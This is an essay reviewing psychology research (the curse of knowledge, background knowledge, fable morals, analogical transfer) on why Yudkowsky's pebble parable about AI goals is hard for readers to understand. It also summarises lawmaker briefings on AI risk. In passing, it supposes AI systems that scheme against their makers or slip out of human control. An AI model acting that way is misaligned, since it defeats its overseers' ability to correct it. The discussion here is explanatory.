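The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of imagining not knowing something you know. Its most famous demonstration comes from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral research at Stanford, which is unpublished and known mostly through summaries. Newton gave people a list of 25 well-known songs, such as "Happy Birthday to You", and asked them to tap the rhythm of one while somebody else tried to name it. According to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, they tapped 120 songs and the listeners identified 2.5%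 of them, or three. A web note also called *Tappers and Listeners* gives the tappers' prediction as 50%. The tappers presumably heard the tune in their heads, while the listeners heard only knocking. Much of this gap comes from the task, though, because tapping removes the melody and the tapper has no way to restore it, whereas a writer can add more explanation.

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, tested whether people would overcome the bias if it cost them money. They gave 51 business students reports on eight real companies up to 1979 and asked them to predict each company's 1980 earnings. They gave two groups of nine other students the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings included. These students traded assets that paid out whatever the first 51 had predicted on average. To trade well, they had to ignore the actual earnings and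 estimate what people who hadn't seen them would predict.

The experimenters expressed the bias as a number, *w*:

guess = *w* × (what actually happened) + (1 − *w*) × (what the uninformed group predicted)

If the first group expected earnings of $4 a share and the company earned $5, an unbiased trader would guess $4, so *w* would be 0. A trader who assumed that everybody knew the result would guess $5, so *w* would be 1. A guess of $4.50 gives a *w* of 0.5. In the experiment, prices settled between the two extremes. The experimenters also paid 32 business students to make the same guesses alone. They told 13 of them the right answer after every guess, but this feedback made no difference. Trading in a market cut the bias by about half. Students who had not seen the 1980 earnings could guess the first group's predictions without systematic error, so the extra knowledge seems to have caused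 the bias.

Camerer and colleagues suggest how this happens with an example from their study, Diamond Shamrock, a company that earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned that an acquisition had temporarily reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents. If you know the 1980 figure, this remark stands out because it explains the increase almost exactly, and you assume everyone noticed it. To the students who didn't know the figure, it was one remark among many. In the pebble story, the clue "But… 13!" similarly seems obvious once you know about the primes.

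In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Keysar and Anne Henly told 40 speakers that sentences such as "Angela killed the man with the gun" were ambiguous, then asked them to say the sentences so that a listener would understand one particular meaning. The speakers thought they had succeeded 72% of the time, but they had actually succeeded 61% of the time. They thought they had been understood in 46% of the cases where listeners misunderstood them, but doubted it in only 12% of the cases where listeners did understand. Schonwald reports in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information* that listeners were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

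Keysar and Henly then played recordings of the speakers to 37 other people who also knew the intended meanings. These overhearers guessed that listeners had understood 56% of the time, slightly below the true figure. If knowing the meaning were enough to make a sentence seem clear, the overhearers should have been as overconfident as the speakers. Keysar suggested that speakers are misled by their own effort and by their awareness of pauses and stresses that nobody else notices.

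A later experiment, *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), found a larger gap. Speakers of Mandarin Chinese said phrases to other Mandarin speakers, and each phrase could have four meanings. The listeners chose the right meaning 44% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. The speakers estimated 70%, and the listeners estimated 85%. Americans who knew no Chinese then heard the recordings. They chose correctly 35% of the time and thought they had done so 65% of the time. The curse of knowledge can't explain the listeners' overconfidence, because nobody had told them the intended meaning. There must also be a more general cause, such as how rarely people learn that they have misunderstood.

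The speakers overestimated by 11 percentage points for Keysar and Henly's ambiguous sentences, 26 for the Mandarin phrases and nearly 50 for Newton's songs, while the informed overhearers didn't overestimate at all. The error varies too much between tasks for these figures to predict how far an author will misjudge a parable, but they make it likely that the author will overestimate how well readers understand it.

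### Why authors cannot test parables on themselves

An author who rereads a parable to check that it is clear already knows what it means. Keysar and another colleague, Bridget Bly, showed how such knowledge affects judgment by teaching people the obsolete idiom "the goose hangs high". They told one group that it meant the future looks good and another that it meant the future looks gloomy. Each group then thought that someone who had never heard the idiom would be more likely to guess the meaning it had been taught. The participants had known that meaning for only a few minutes, whereas Yudkowsky had been writing about the ideas in the pebble story for years.

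Friends are not much better as test readers. In *The closeness-communication bias*, Carter, Epley and colleagues found that people who tried to convey a particular meaning with an ambiguous phrase overestimated their success more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger. They think people watch for differences in a stranger's point of view but watch less carefully with someone close. A writer who tests a parable on fellow members of a small community has this problem, and those readers also already know the ideas.

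Plain language may even make things worse. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italians overestimated their understanding of a speaker more in Spanish than in a Chinese dialect, because the familiar sounds made them overconfident. Nobody has tested whether parables have the same effect, but it seems plausible. A story about pebbles contains no unfamiliar word like "orthogonality" to alert readers that they are missing something.

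The results from the overhearers suggest that an editor who knows what a parable is supposed to mean, but didn't write it, might judge its clarity better than the author. Testing it on new readers is more reliable still, if the author asks them something harder than whether they understood. Yudkowsky discovered what his listener didn't know by asking about a banana. For the pebble story, the question could be whether Biko's machine would have changed its goal, and why.

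### Distance or disagreement

Yudkowsky's account of how the problem evolved is a conjecture. One commenter doubted that everyone in a hunter-gatherer band knew the same things, because shamans in some isolated cultures today train for years and can't explain everything they learn to whoever asks. Others showed how easy such stories are to invent when one proposed an evolutionary reason for children to believe whatever adults tell them and another gave an equally neat reason for children to be sceptical and adults gullible. The experimental finding that people overestimate how well others understand them doesn't depend on any evolutionary explanation.

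The biologist example supports Yudkowsky's point less well than he suggests. Another commenter pointed out that a creationist may understand the argument from simplicity and reply that "God did it" is simpler. Explaining the step before that argument might show why the reply fails, but it could equally reveal a disagreement that no amount of background would remove.

Some readers of these posts drew a lesson for listeners too. If an expert's argument seems to have a hole in it, they reasoned, the hole is probably in your own knowledge. In an established science this is often right. Thousands of people have checked the main arguments, and a newcomer's first objection is rarely new. But how far to trust the expert depends on how reliable such arguments usually are. Suppose that newcomers see a hole in half of all sound arguments and in nine out of ten bad ones. In a field where 90% of the arguments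 are sound, an argument that seems to have a hole is still 83% likely to be sound. In a field where only half are, the figure drops to 36%. (These numbers are invented too.)

Arguments about superintelligence are closer to the second kind of field, at least in that nobody can check them against a superintelligence. They also tend to be long. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that a long informal argument is very unlikely to be valid if every step has some chance of being faulty. This is the same multiplication as before, applied to the author's reasoning instead of the reader's understanding. If each of the six steps independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 26%, even if the reader understood every one.

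Attributing a disagreement to inferential distance can protect a bad argument, because any objection can be taken as proof that the objector hasn't read enough. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* reports the economist Robin Hanson's observation that small groups with surprising beliefs develop their own language, which sceptical outsiders seldom bother to learn. The outsiders then attack the belief as implausible in general without addressing the specific arguments, and the insiders can fairly complain about this. But it is also fair for critics to ask why they should learn a whole vocabulary to evaluate a claim that looks wrong. One of Yudkowsky's commenters defended the critics, arguing that people who accept claims many steps beyond their own knowledge can't tell truth from humbug. Another, commenting on *Double Illusion of Transparency*, thought that the most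 common reason something is hard to explain is that it is nonsense.

The best way to tell whether distance is the problem is to ask for the missing step. If it is, an explainer who understands the subject should be able to supply the step, given enough time, and the objection should go away or become more precise. Luke Muehlhauser could say exactly which argument he couldn't find in the metaethics series, so telling him he was too many steps away would have been a mistake.

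### Explaining step by step in conversation

Someone explaining face to face can look for the missing steps one at a time. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes doing this with more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies between late 2024 and May 2025. The briefings were for ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation of the most advanced AI. Around 80 to 85% of the members were only somewhat familiar with AI and had mostly used it for small tasks such as help with a speech.

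The post quotes Yudkowsky on explainers who take one step back when they need two. It advises explainers to assume no prior knowledge, replace jargon with plain descriptions, and explain how AI systems work before talking about ones that scheme. García Martínez found that the idea of losing control of an AI confused some listeners because they thought an engineer must have programmed its behavior. So the briefings used the slogan "AI is grown, not built" and explained that engineers write ordinary software line by line, but modern AI learns from large amounts of data and even its developers don't really understand how it works. The idea of losing control made sense to these listeners only after that explanation.

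Other obstacles were beliefs that nobody had thought to mention. One parliamentarian said that a company's board would stop it from building a dangerous AI, because "That is what boards are for!" Others assumed that an AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its makers. When somebody says only "That won't happen", García Martínez recommends asking questions until the underlying belief is clear, then challenging it gently, for instance by asking whether boards always prevent harm. Yudkowsky, writing in 2008, couldn't question his readers this way and would have had to guess that some of them trusted company boards.

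One in three of the lawmakers publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, which calls AI an extinction risk. García Martínez considers this a better sign than compliments, since politicians are usually too polite to call a meeting a waste of time. But it is weak evidence for explaining step by step, because it comes from an advocate's account of their own work, and no comparison group heard a different pitch. The post also recommends opening with a 2023 statement on extinction risk and its signatories, who include Nobel laureates and the heads of the leading AI companies, because a stranger who simply asserts the risk has little credibility. Some lawmakers may have supported the campaign because of those names, without following the argument.

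The briefings also gave lawmakers short, memorable lines to repeat when colleagues or constituents asked why they had signed. Politicians need such lines, but the man in Yudkowsky's chat channel had one too. García Martínez recommends trying out new arguments on politicians' staff first, because they gave more useful feedback than the politicians did, asking more questions and admitting what they didn't understand.

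## How prior knowledge changes what a story means

To understand a parable, a reader has to know the words, follow the events and find the theme, the general claim that the events illustrate. Most of the words in the pebble story are ordinary, and its war over heap sizes is easy to follow. But its theme, that intelligence alone won't give a machine its makers' values, appears nowhere in the text. A reader could correctly answer every question about Biko and the war over 1957 without having thought of it.

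Vipond and Hunt call listening "point-driven" when people try to work out the storyteller's point. They think we normally listen to stories in conversation this way. In conversation, we usually know the teller and why the subject came up. A reader who follows a link to a story about pebbles may know neither, and has to rely on prior knowledge of the subject the story stands for.

### Knowing the topic in advance

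Psychology Rocks' *Bransford and Johnson (1972)* prints in full a passage saying that a newspaper is better than a magazine, that the seashore is better than the street, that birds are rarely a problem, and that you can use a rock as an anchor. The passage contains no difficult words, but it makes no sense until you learn that it is about flying a kite.

John Bransford and Marcia Johnson measured how much this kind of information helps in *Contextual Prerequisites for Understanding* (1972). They played high-school students a recording that mentioned balloons, a closed window, an electric wire and a string that might break. A drawing explained it by showing a man in the street serenading a woman high above him, with balloons holding his loudspeaker up to her window. Students who saw the drawing first remembered 8.0 of the passage's 14 ideas on average. Those who never saw it remembered 3.6,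 and so did those who saw it only after the recording. Students who heard the recording twice without the drawing remembered only 3.8.

Some students saw a different drawing beforehand, with the same objects in the wrong arrangement. They remembered 4.0 ideas, so knowing which objects the passage would mention barely helped them if they didn't know how the objects fitted together. Telling newcomers that the pebble story is "about AI and morality" might help about as little.

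Bransford and Johnson got similar results with a passage that begins "The procedure is actually quite simple" and describes washing clothes without saying so. People who were told the topic beforehand remembered 5.8 of its 18 ideas on average, compared with 2.8 for people who were never told and 2.7 for people who were told afterwards.

The late explanations may have failed partly because the listeners could not hear the passage again. Someone who learns from a comment that the correct heaps contain a prime number of pebbles can reread the story. But readers will not look for an explanation unless they suspect they are missing something. Bransford and Johnson's listeners knew they were lost when they had not seen the drawing. They rated the balloon passage 2.3 out of 7 for ease of understanding, compared with 6.1 among those who had seen the drawing first. The pebble story makes sense as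 a comedy about foolish aliens, so newcomers have much less reason to feel lost.

### One passage, two stories

In *Frameworks for Comprehending Discourse* (1976), Anderson, Reynolds and colleagues studied passages that make sense in more than one way. One began, "Rocky slowly got up from the mat, planning his escape," and later mentioned a weak charge, a strong lock and a severe penalty for early roughness. Most people think Rocky is in prison, but every sentence also fits a wrestler trying to break an opponent's hold. A second passage, about four friends who meet on Saturday night, can be read as describing either a card game or a music rehearsal.

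The experimenters had 30 students from weight-lifting classes and 30 music education students read both passages, then take a multiple-choice test in which every question had two correct answers, one for each interpretation. For example, a student could correctly say that Rocky was punished by being arrested or by his opponent being given points. The weightlifters chose the correct wrestling answer 64% of the time, and the music students chose it 28% of the time. For the other passage, the music students chose the correct musical answer 71% of the time, compared with 29% for the weightlifters.

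All the weightlifters were men and all the music students were women, so the groups differed in more than knowledge. *Background Knowledge and Comprehension* adds that the students took part in their own classes, which may have put wrestling or music in their minds. But Anderson and colleagues also asked 60 ordinary psychology students about their experience of cards and music. Their answers predicted fairly well how they interpreted the Saturday-night passage, with a correlation of 0.53.

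Averaged across the two passages, 62% of readers said that a second meaning had never occurred to them, and another 20% thought of one only during the test or the questionnaire that followed. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that people switch interpretations when a text becomes hard to fit to their first one, as with a surprise ending. The pebble story has no such ending to correct a reader who agrees with the Pebblesorters.

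The weightlifters and the music students remembered equal amounts, and nearly a third of the written recalls gave no clear sign of which story the student thought they had read. Retelling the pebble story would therefore be a poor test of whether people understood it. Someone who thinks it defends relativism could retell it as accurately as someone who thinks it is a warning about AI.

Anderson and colleagues also describe earlier interviews with gifted physics students who used Newton's terms, such as "force" and "momentum", though many still believed that a ball needs a constant push to keep moving at a constant speed. They suggest that people often absorb a counterexample into what they already believe. A reader who thinks that intelligence brings wisdom could do this with the Pebblesorters by deciding that they aren't intelligent enough yet.

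### How much knowledge is enough

General reading skill can't fully replace knowledge of the subject. Edutopia's *Research Zeroes In on a Barrier to Reading (Plus, Tips for Teachers)* describes an experiment by Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie in which students read about a baseball game. Among those who knew little about baseball, good readers were no better at recalling or summarising the text than poor readers. By analogy, a well-educated newcomer to AI alignment could have more trouble with a parable about it than a weaker reader who knows the subject.

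O'Reilly, Wang and Sabatini (2019), in *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?*, tested 3,534 American high-school students on their knowledge of ecology, then gave them several texts on the subject and 34 questions. The questions asked students to summarise the texts, spot opinions and errors, and apply the ideas more broadly. Comprehension rose only slightly with knowledge among students who scored below about 59% on the knowledge test, but rose steeply among those who scored above it. The standardised slope of comprehension against knowledge was 0.18 below that threshold and 0.81 above it.

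If parables work the same way, an author who gives complete beginners one more fact may see no improvement and wrongly conclude that background doesn't matter. But the study compared different students without teaching them anything, so it can't show that raising a student's score above 59% would improve their reading. The exact threshold may also depend partly on the test. Most of its items asked whether a word had to do with ecosystems, and a student who guessed would get half of these right. Small differences between low scorers could therefore be mostly luck, which would weaken the link between their scores and their reading even if every bit of real knowledge helped.

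According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Lack of Background Knowledge Can Hinder Reading Comprehension*, recognising "ecosystems", "habitat" and "species" as relevant predicted comprehension better than recognising "bioremediation" or "fauna". For the pebble story, the equivalent of "habitat" is probably the ordinary idea that a program pursues whatever goal it has, and a reader who has that idea can manage without the word "orthogonality".

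More knowledge doesn't always help. Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues combined 8,776 results in *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, and note that prior knowledge can help learning in some ways and interfere with it in others. Luke Muehlhauser suspected that his training in philosophical vocabulary caused some of his trouble with Yudkowsky's essays.

### How readers find the point of a fable

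*A Model For Understanding The Points of Stories* (Dorfman, 1985) describes a procedure that readers might use to find the point of a simple story. The reader starts from how things turn out for each character, finds the action that led to this outcome, and describes the action in general terms. The reader then concludes that people should do it if it ended well and avoid it if it ended badly. For example, the tortoise wins the race by plodding on, so people should be diligent, and the hare loses by taking a nap, so they shouldn't be overconfident.

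If the hare wins, readers who take the moral only from the outcome would conclude that overconfidence is good. Dorfman proposes that readers also compare the outcome with their own beliefs about justice. When a good character suffers or a bad one prospers, they may decide that the author is being ironic and complaining about an unfair world.

Dorfman tested this on adults with Aesop's fables, versions in which the main character's outcome was reversed, and stories with no point, in which the outcome had nothing to do with what the characters did. Readers could state a point for 97% of the ordinary fables, 77% of the reversed ones and 46% of the stories with no point. About 81% of the answers for ordinary fables followed from the outcome and 1% were ironic. For the reversed fables, 31% of the answers followed from the outcome, 32% were ironic, 13% were something else and 25% gave no point.

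The paper is short, describes its evidence as preliminary and doesn't give the number of readers. It still suggests two reasons why the warning about AI in the pebble story is hard to find. First, Dorfman's procedure starts from an outcome, and the story ends before anybody finds out what the machine will do. Second, the events that do have outcomes, the scattering of Biko's heaps and the end of the war over 1957, are both about whether opinions on correctness can improve. This may be why so many commenters found a lesson about morality and paid less attention to the AI.

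The other reason is that readers can miss the irony. Almost everyone believes that hard work deserves a reward, which is the belief a reader needs to see that something is wrong when the hare wins. Even so, only about a third of the answers were ironic. The pebble story's irony depends on the much less common belief that a clever machine might keep a bad goal, and the readers who lack that belief are the ones it is most important to reach.

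Dorfman's readers also found points in nearly half of the stories that had none. A reader's confident statement of a parable's point is therefore weak evidence that the author intended that point, or any point at all. *Understanding the points of fables* (Dorfman and Brewer, 1994) later reported a fuller test of a model of how readers understand the morals of fables.

Many editions of Aesop avoid the problem by printing the moral below the fable. *The Role of Explicit Moral Points in Fable Reading* (Hanauer and Waksman, 2000) reports that earlier researchers thought such summary statements could remind readers of what they already know, help them connect the parts of the text, and direct their attention. A moral at the end of the pebble story could direct any reader's attention and help them connect its parts, but it couldn't remind newcomers of ideas about AI they had never encountered.

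### Following the events and missing the theme

The clearest evidence that people can follow a story and still miss its theme comes from children. Narvaez, Gleason and colleagues wrote four stories about moral dilemmas for *Moral Theme Comprehension in Children* (1999) and gave them to 50 third graders, 54 fifth graders and 28 adults. In one, a girl called Kim is on a cross-country trip with her family when a gas station cashier gives her too much change, and she returns it. The intended theme is that you should be honest with everyone, including strangers.

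After each story, the participants read four short tales and tried to choose the one with the same theme. The correct tale had different characters and actions. Another copied the original's actions but had a different theme, and the other two shared only its characters or its setting. Across the four stories, third graders chose correctly 11% of the time, fifth graders 45% and adults 91%.

The third graders did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. They preferred the tale with the same actions. Older participants also chose that tale more often than the other wrong answers, but less often than the third graders did. The experimenters had used true-or-false questions to check how well everyone followed the events, such as whether some boxes fell over in the store. The age groups still differed greatly after the experimenters adjusted for these scores, and the two groups of children still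 differed after they also adjusted for standardised reading scores.

The adults' 91% is encouraging for parables, because it suggests that most adults can find the theme of a short story when it concerns something as familiar as honesty. When they had to pick the two correct messages from a written list, 93% found both for Kim's story, but only 54% did for a story about a girl who holds a gate shut through a stormy night to save the town's cattle. These adults were also students in educational psychology classes who did the task at home, without a time limit.

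Adults do have more trouble with unfamiliar subjects. Narvaez and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Peter Afflerbach, which found that expert readers worked out the main idea of a text automatically much more often when they knew the topic. Afflerbach concluded that readers who don't know the topic usually have to make a deliberate effort to find the main idea. An intelligent adult who knows nothing about AI and reads the pebble story for fun is closer to the position of those readers, and has no particular reason to make the effort.

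The matching task is an imperfect measure of understanding because it doesn't show why a child failed. The experimenters point out that the child might have failed to notice the message, forgotten it, been unable to put it into general terms, or been unable to apply it to the new tale. Even adults who have understood a story's lesson have difficulty applying it to a new case.

### Why stories can still be easier

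Still, readers generally find stories easier than essays, so Yudkowsky had reason not to write only essays. *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) combined 150 comparisons from 37 articles, with 33,078 participants in total. People understood and remembered stories better than expository texts, which explain or inform, by 0.55 of a standard deviation. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average person reading a story would do better than about 71% of those reading an essay. The advantage was 0.48 for comprehension and 0.72 for memory, but the difference could be due to chance.

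The results varied widely, and essays did better in some studies. The memory studies also showed signs of publication bias, meaning researchers may have left unfavourable results unpublished. Most of the studies compared stories and essays about different things, which is the most serious limitation for anyone choosing between a parable and an essay. In the eight studies that tried to keep the content the same, the average advantage was about as large (0.57), but the margin of error ran from −0.13 to 1.27, so there may be no advantage.

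In *Learning and memory of factual content from narrative and expository text*, Wolfe and Mienko taught 90 undergraduates the same content about the circulatory system through either a story or an expository text. In the figures that Mar and colleagues took from the paper, students remembered 34% of the story and 30 or 31% of the expository texts. They scored 17% on comprehension after the story and 18 or 20% after the expository texts. On these figures, the story format made very little difference to what students learned.

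Mar and colleagues think stories are easier to understand partly because they deal with things readers know from life. If a character's friends hold a party without inviting her, the author doesn't need to say that she is hurt. Readers of the pebble story can work out why legions of imitators followed a Great Leader, or why politicians avoid taking a position on large heaps. But they can't work out from everyday experience how a machine would decide whether to change its own goal.

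So stories can be easier to understand in general even if the pebble story's theme is hard to find. The studies mostly asked people to recall a text or answer questions about it, and a similar test of the pebble story would ask how the war ended. *Children's Comprehension of Narrative and Expository Texts* mentions an earlier finding that prior knowledge predicts children's comprehension of expository texts better than it predicts their comprehension of stories. That makes sense if the questions about stories concern events, which need less special knowledge. A question about what the pebble story implies for AI would need much more special knowledge.

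A reader who gets lost in an essay on AI goals still knows its topic, which is also an advantage of expository text, though comprehension scores don't capture it.

### Gaps that help readers who know the subject

Danielle McNamara, Eileen Kintsch and colleagues found in *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (1996) that supplying all the background a reader might lack can make a text worse for people who know the subject. They gave junior-high students one of four versions of a biology text, which differed in how clearly they connected one sentence to the next and each part to the whole.

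Students who knew little biology did better with the version that made everything explicit, while those who knew more did better with the version that left the most out, apparently because they had to work out the missing connections themselves. The more knowledgeable students showed this benefit when they had to draw inferences, solve problems or sort key words into groups, which requires understanding the subject. It didn't appear in the same way when they only had to remember what the text had said.

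Editing Research's *How less clarity could improve active processing* (2022) quotes researchers' conclusion that "overly explicit writing is not only annoying" but stops readers from thinking about the content. It suggests that writers of educational texts could leave out some of their "therefores" so that students make the connections themselves. This is good advice only if students can make those connections. In a later study of fourth graders, McNamara and two colleagues concluded that adding linking words without explanation probably wouldn't be enough to help young readers with difficult texts.

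Research on teaching methods suggests the same. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a recent meta-analysis of 60 studies and almost 6,000 people, in which students with little prior knowledge learned more when they had more support. Support that helps beginners can hold back advanced students, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect.

The pebble story may work like the biology text with the most gaps. Yudkowsky never says that the correct heaps are prime, that the Pebblesorters stand for us, or that an AI with the wrong goal would keep it. Readers who had followed his series could fill in all of this themselves, and doing so may have helped them understand and remember the argument. The commenters who argued over whether 21 refuted 42 clearly enjoyed the work. A newcomer who can't fill in these points misses the argument and reads only a funny story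 about pebbles.

This is an inference from a school biology text, which at least stated its subject and contained no feigned agreement with a mistaken character. Even readers who knew the series might not fill the gaps as Yudkowsky intended.

Some gaps in the pebble story are easier to fill than others. Nearly every adult learned about prime numbers at school, so a reader who misses them usually knows enough to spot them, and a hint that the numbers follow a rule would probably be enough. But if newcomers were told that an AI with the wrong goal would never correct it, many would ask why not, and the story doesn't explain why.

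## Carrying the lesson from the story to AI

A reader who sees that intelligence won't give Biko's machine the right goal has so far learned something only about Pebblesorters. Applying it to AI takes what psychologists call analogical transfer, in which a person uses the structure of one case (the source) to reason about another (the target). For the pebble story, it has four steps:

1. Notice that the story bears on something other than pebbles.
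2. Match the parts, such as Biko's machine with an AI that has the wrong goal.
3. Carry the conclusion over. Biko's machine would keep its goal however clever it became, so a real AI with the wrong goal would too.
4. Check that the conclusion holds, by asking whether real AI differs from Biko's machine in a way that changes the result.

### The fortress and the tumour

The best-known experiments on these steps use a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor wants to use a kind of ray to destroy a patient's inoperable stomach tumour. At full strength the ray also destroys the healthy tissue in its path, and at low strength it affects neither the tissue nor the tumour. The best answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet. Only two of Duncker's 42 subjects thought of this, and both needed prompting.

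*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) includes a story with the same structure. A general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, but the ruler has mined them so that a large force would set off the mines but small groups can pass safely. The general splits his army into small groups and sends each down a different road, and they all reach the fortress at the same time.

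In the first experiment, ten students read this story and heard that it might help with the tumour problem. All ten found the converging-rays solution, although three did so only after the experimenter told them to look back at the story. None of the ten students who were given no story found it.

In a later experiment, Gick and Holyoak hid the connection by asking 27 students to memorise three stories, supposedly for a memory test, with the fortress story in the middle. After a short break, the students tackled the tumour problem. Twelve of them read in their instructions that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of those 12 found the solution. Only 3 of the other 15 did, and probably only one of those had used the story. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well.

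In the last experiment, 17 students memorised only the fortress story, and 7 of them solved the problem without a hint. When the experimenters told the others to use the story, another 6 succeeded.

| What the students had | Found the converging rays |
|---|---|
| No fortress story | 0–10% |
| Fortress story among three, no hint | 20% |
| Fortress story among three, with a hint | 92% |
| Fortress story alone, no hint | 41% |
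| The same students after a hint | 76% |

These groups were small, but the pattern has held up. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, found the same benefit from a hint. According to Pedone (2001), typically about 10% of people solve the problem with no story, 30% solve it with the story, and roughly another 50% solve it after a hint. Subtracting the 10% who would have solved it anyway, the story helped about 20% of people without a hint and 70% once they had one. So about seven in ten people could use the story, but five of those seven didn't think to use it until they got the hint.

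One student who had no hint did see a connection, but only that the general had solved his problem "using methods that were not very obvious or usual." That is accurate, but it doesn't help solve the doctor's problem. A reader who concludes from the Pebblesorters that clever people can be wrong has learned something about as vague, which won't help them think about an AI's goals.

Thinking about the problem beforehand didn't help either. Gick and Holyoak had another 20 students spend ten minutes on the tumour problem before reading the fortress story. Two solved it in that time, and only seven more solved it after reading the story without a hint. A person who already worries about AI could similarly read the pebble story and not connect the two.

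Readers of a parable have an advantage over these students, who thought they were taking a memory test, because they usually suspect that the story is about something else. They may still be unable to tell what, like the commenter who asked what the story about pebbles was a metaphor of.

### What brings a story to mind

The psychologist Dedre Gentner argues that similar characters and objects bring an old story to mind, but that shared structure, meaning that similar causes lead to similar effects, is what makes one case a good guide to another.

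In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) asked students to read 32 short stories. About a week later, they gave the students new stories and told them to write down any of the earlier stories that came to mind. In one of the earlier stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk called Karla and misses because his arrows have no feathers. Karla realises that he wants her feathers and gives him some, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again.

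Some students later read about an eagle who gives a hunter some of her feathers in return for his promise not to attack her. He then kills her with an arrow fitted with those feathers. Other students read about Zerdia, a small country that makes the world's best computers. A neighbour attacks it with badly aimed missiles, Zerdia offers to sell the neighbour computers, and the neighbour promises never to attack again. Zerdia's story has the same plot as Karla's, although the eagle looks more like Karla.

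In their second experiment, lookalikes such as the eagle story reminded students of the old story 53% of the time, while stories with the same structure, such as Zerdia's, did so 12% of the time. Other students rated how well they could predict one story from the other on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave the lookalikes 2.70 and the structural matches 4.16. Students could recognise a good comparison when they had both stories in front of them, but the comparisons they remembered were mostly bad. In a further experiment, even stories that shared only characters and objects with the old story, and not its events, reminded students of it 17% of the time, compared with 7% for structural matches.

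Pebbles and software have almost no obvious features in common, so someone who enjoyed the pebble story last year and now reads that a chatbot has misbehaved is more likely to think of a film about a murderous computer than of the pebbles.

The Pebblesorters in the pebble story are about to build an AI, which should help readers notice that the story has something to do with AI. It doesn't help them see that the Pebblesorters stand for humans and the heaps for moral judgements, because neither looks like what it stands for. A reader who connects only the story's AI to real AI learns that Pebblesorters should be careful with AI, but not how that lesson applies to humans.

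The early readers who were following the metaethics series had a hint to look for a point about morality instead, which may be another reason so many of them ignored the AI.

Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, separately varied a story's surface and structural similarity to the doctor's problem. They wrote four versions of a story in which someone repairs an expensive light bulb by aiming several weak beams at its filament. Two versions used lasers, which resemble the doctor's rays, and two used ultrasound. The reason for using weak beams also varied. In two versions, a strong beam would break the glass, just as a strong ray would harm the patient. In the other two, the laboratory had no single machine powerful enough.

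| What the story had | Solved the tumour problem before a hint | Solved it in total, after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers | 51% | 68% |
| Ultrasound | 26% | 64% |
| Glass that would break | 54% | 78% |
| Machines that were too weak | 23% | 54% |

The hint almost erased the advantage of lasers over ultrasound, but the difference between the two reasons remained, because students who read about weak machines had learned a solution that fitted the doctor's problem less well. If parables work the same way, telling readers that the pebble story is about AI should make up for the strangeness of the pebbles, but it won't make up for any mismatch between the story and AI.

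Strong surface likeness can also make the hint unnecessary. In another experiment, Holyoak and Koh tested psychology students whose textbook had covered the tumour problem. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, 81% of them thought of converging lasers for the light bulb without any hint, compared with 10% of students with other textbooks.

### Who supplies the hint

These results suggest that readers who already know the argument about AI goals will supply the hint themselves, while newcomers will need somebody to give it to them. Nobody appears to have tested this with parables. When the Pebblesorters say that Biko's machine would surely rewrite its own code, readers who know the argument will recognise a claim they have heard people make about real AI.

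Knowledge should help with other steps too. Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that as people read a new problem, they pick out features that may bring an older problem to mind. An expert who reads about a new AI system might pick out the goal its makers trained it to pursue. A newcomer is more likely to pick out that it talks or runs on a computer, and neither feature brings to mind heaps of 91.

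Gentner and colleagues describe a 1988 study in which Laura Novick gave expert and novice mathematicians some practice problems, then a new problem to solve. Some of the practice problems only looked like the new one, while others looked different but worked the same way. Experts and novices both often began with a lookalike, but the experts rejected it more quickly. This suggests that expertise helps at least as much in rejecting bad comparisons as in finding good ones. So an expert reading a parable about AI is better placed than a newcomer to see where the comparison fails.

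A hint might also help newcomers less than it helped the students. The students knew what tumours and rays are, and they had the doctor's problem in front of them, with its restrictions spelled out. A newcomer who hears only that the pebble story is about AI is more like a student told to apply the fortress story to a problem they have never seen. The hint would have to include some explanation of AI, such as that a program pursues whatever goal it has.

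Some evidence suggests that analogies can help beginners. *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts* reports that people answered basic questions more accurately after a literal explanation, but answered questions that required inferences more accurately after an explanation that used an analogy. The pattern was especially strong among science novices. This is encouraging for parables, because readers always have to infer the point. But the people in the study were reading explanations of scientific concepts, so they presumably knew what they were meant to learn about. The result is therefore better evidence for using pebbles to explain AI than for leaving readers to discover that the pebbles have anything to do with AI.

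### Comparing two stories

Adding a moral to a single parable may not do much to help readers apply its lesson to AI. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) gave students one story, then stated its principle for some, showed others a diagram of it, and asked others to summarise the story. None of this helped much. But the same statements and diagrams became very useful when students had two stories with the same solution.

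In the second story, a fire chief puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw buckets of water at it all at once. Armies and buckets have little in common except the method, so comparing the stories draws attention to it. Students who described what the two stories had in common often worked out the general principle without being asked, and the better their descriptions captured it, the more likely they were to solve the tumour problem.

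The moral that failed with one story was a general principle, "many small forces can succeed where one large force can't". It lacked an instruction to apply the story to the tumour problem, which the hint "use the story" provides. For the pebble story, the principle would be "intelligence doesn't determine goals" and the hint would be "this is about the AI that companies are building now". Going by these experiments, a writer who can add only one should add the hint.

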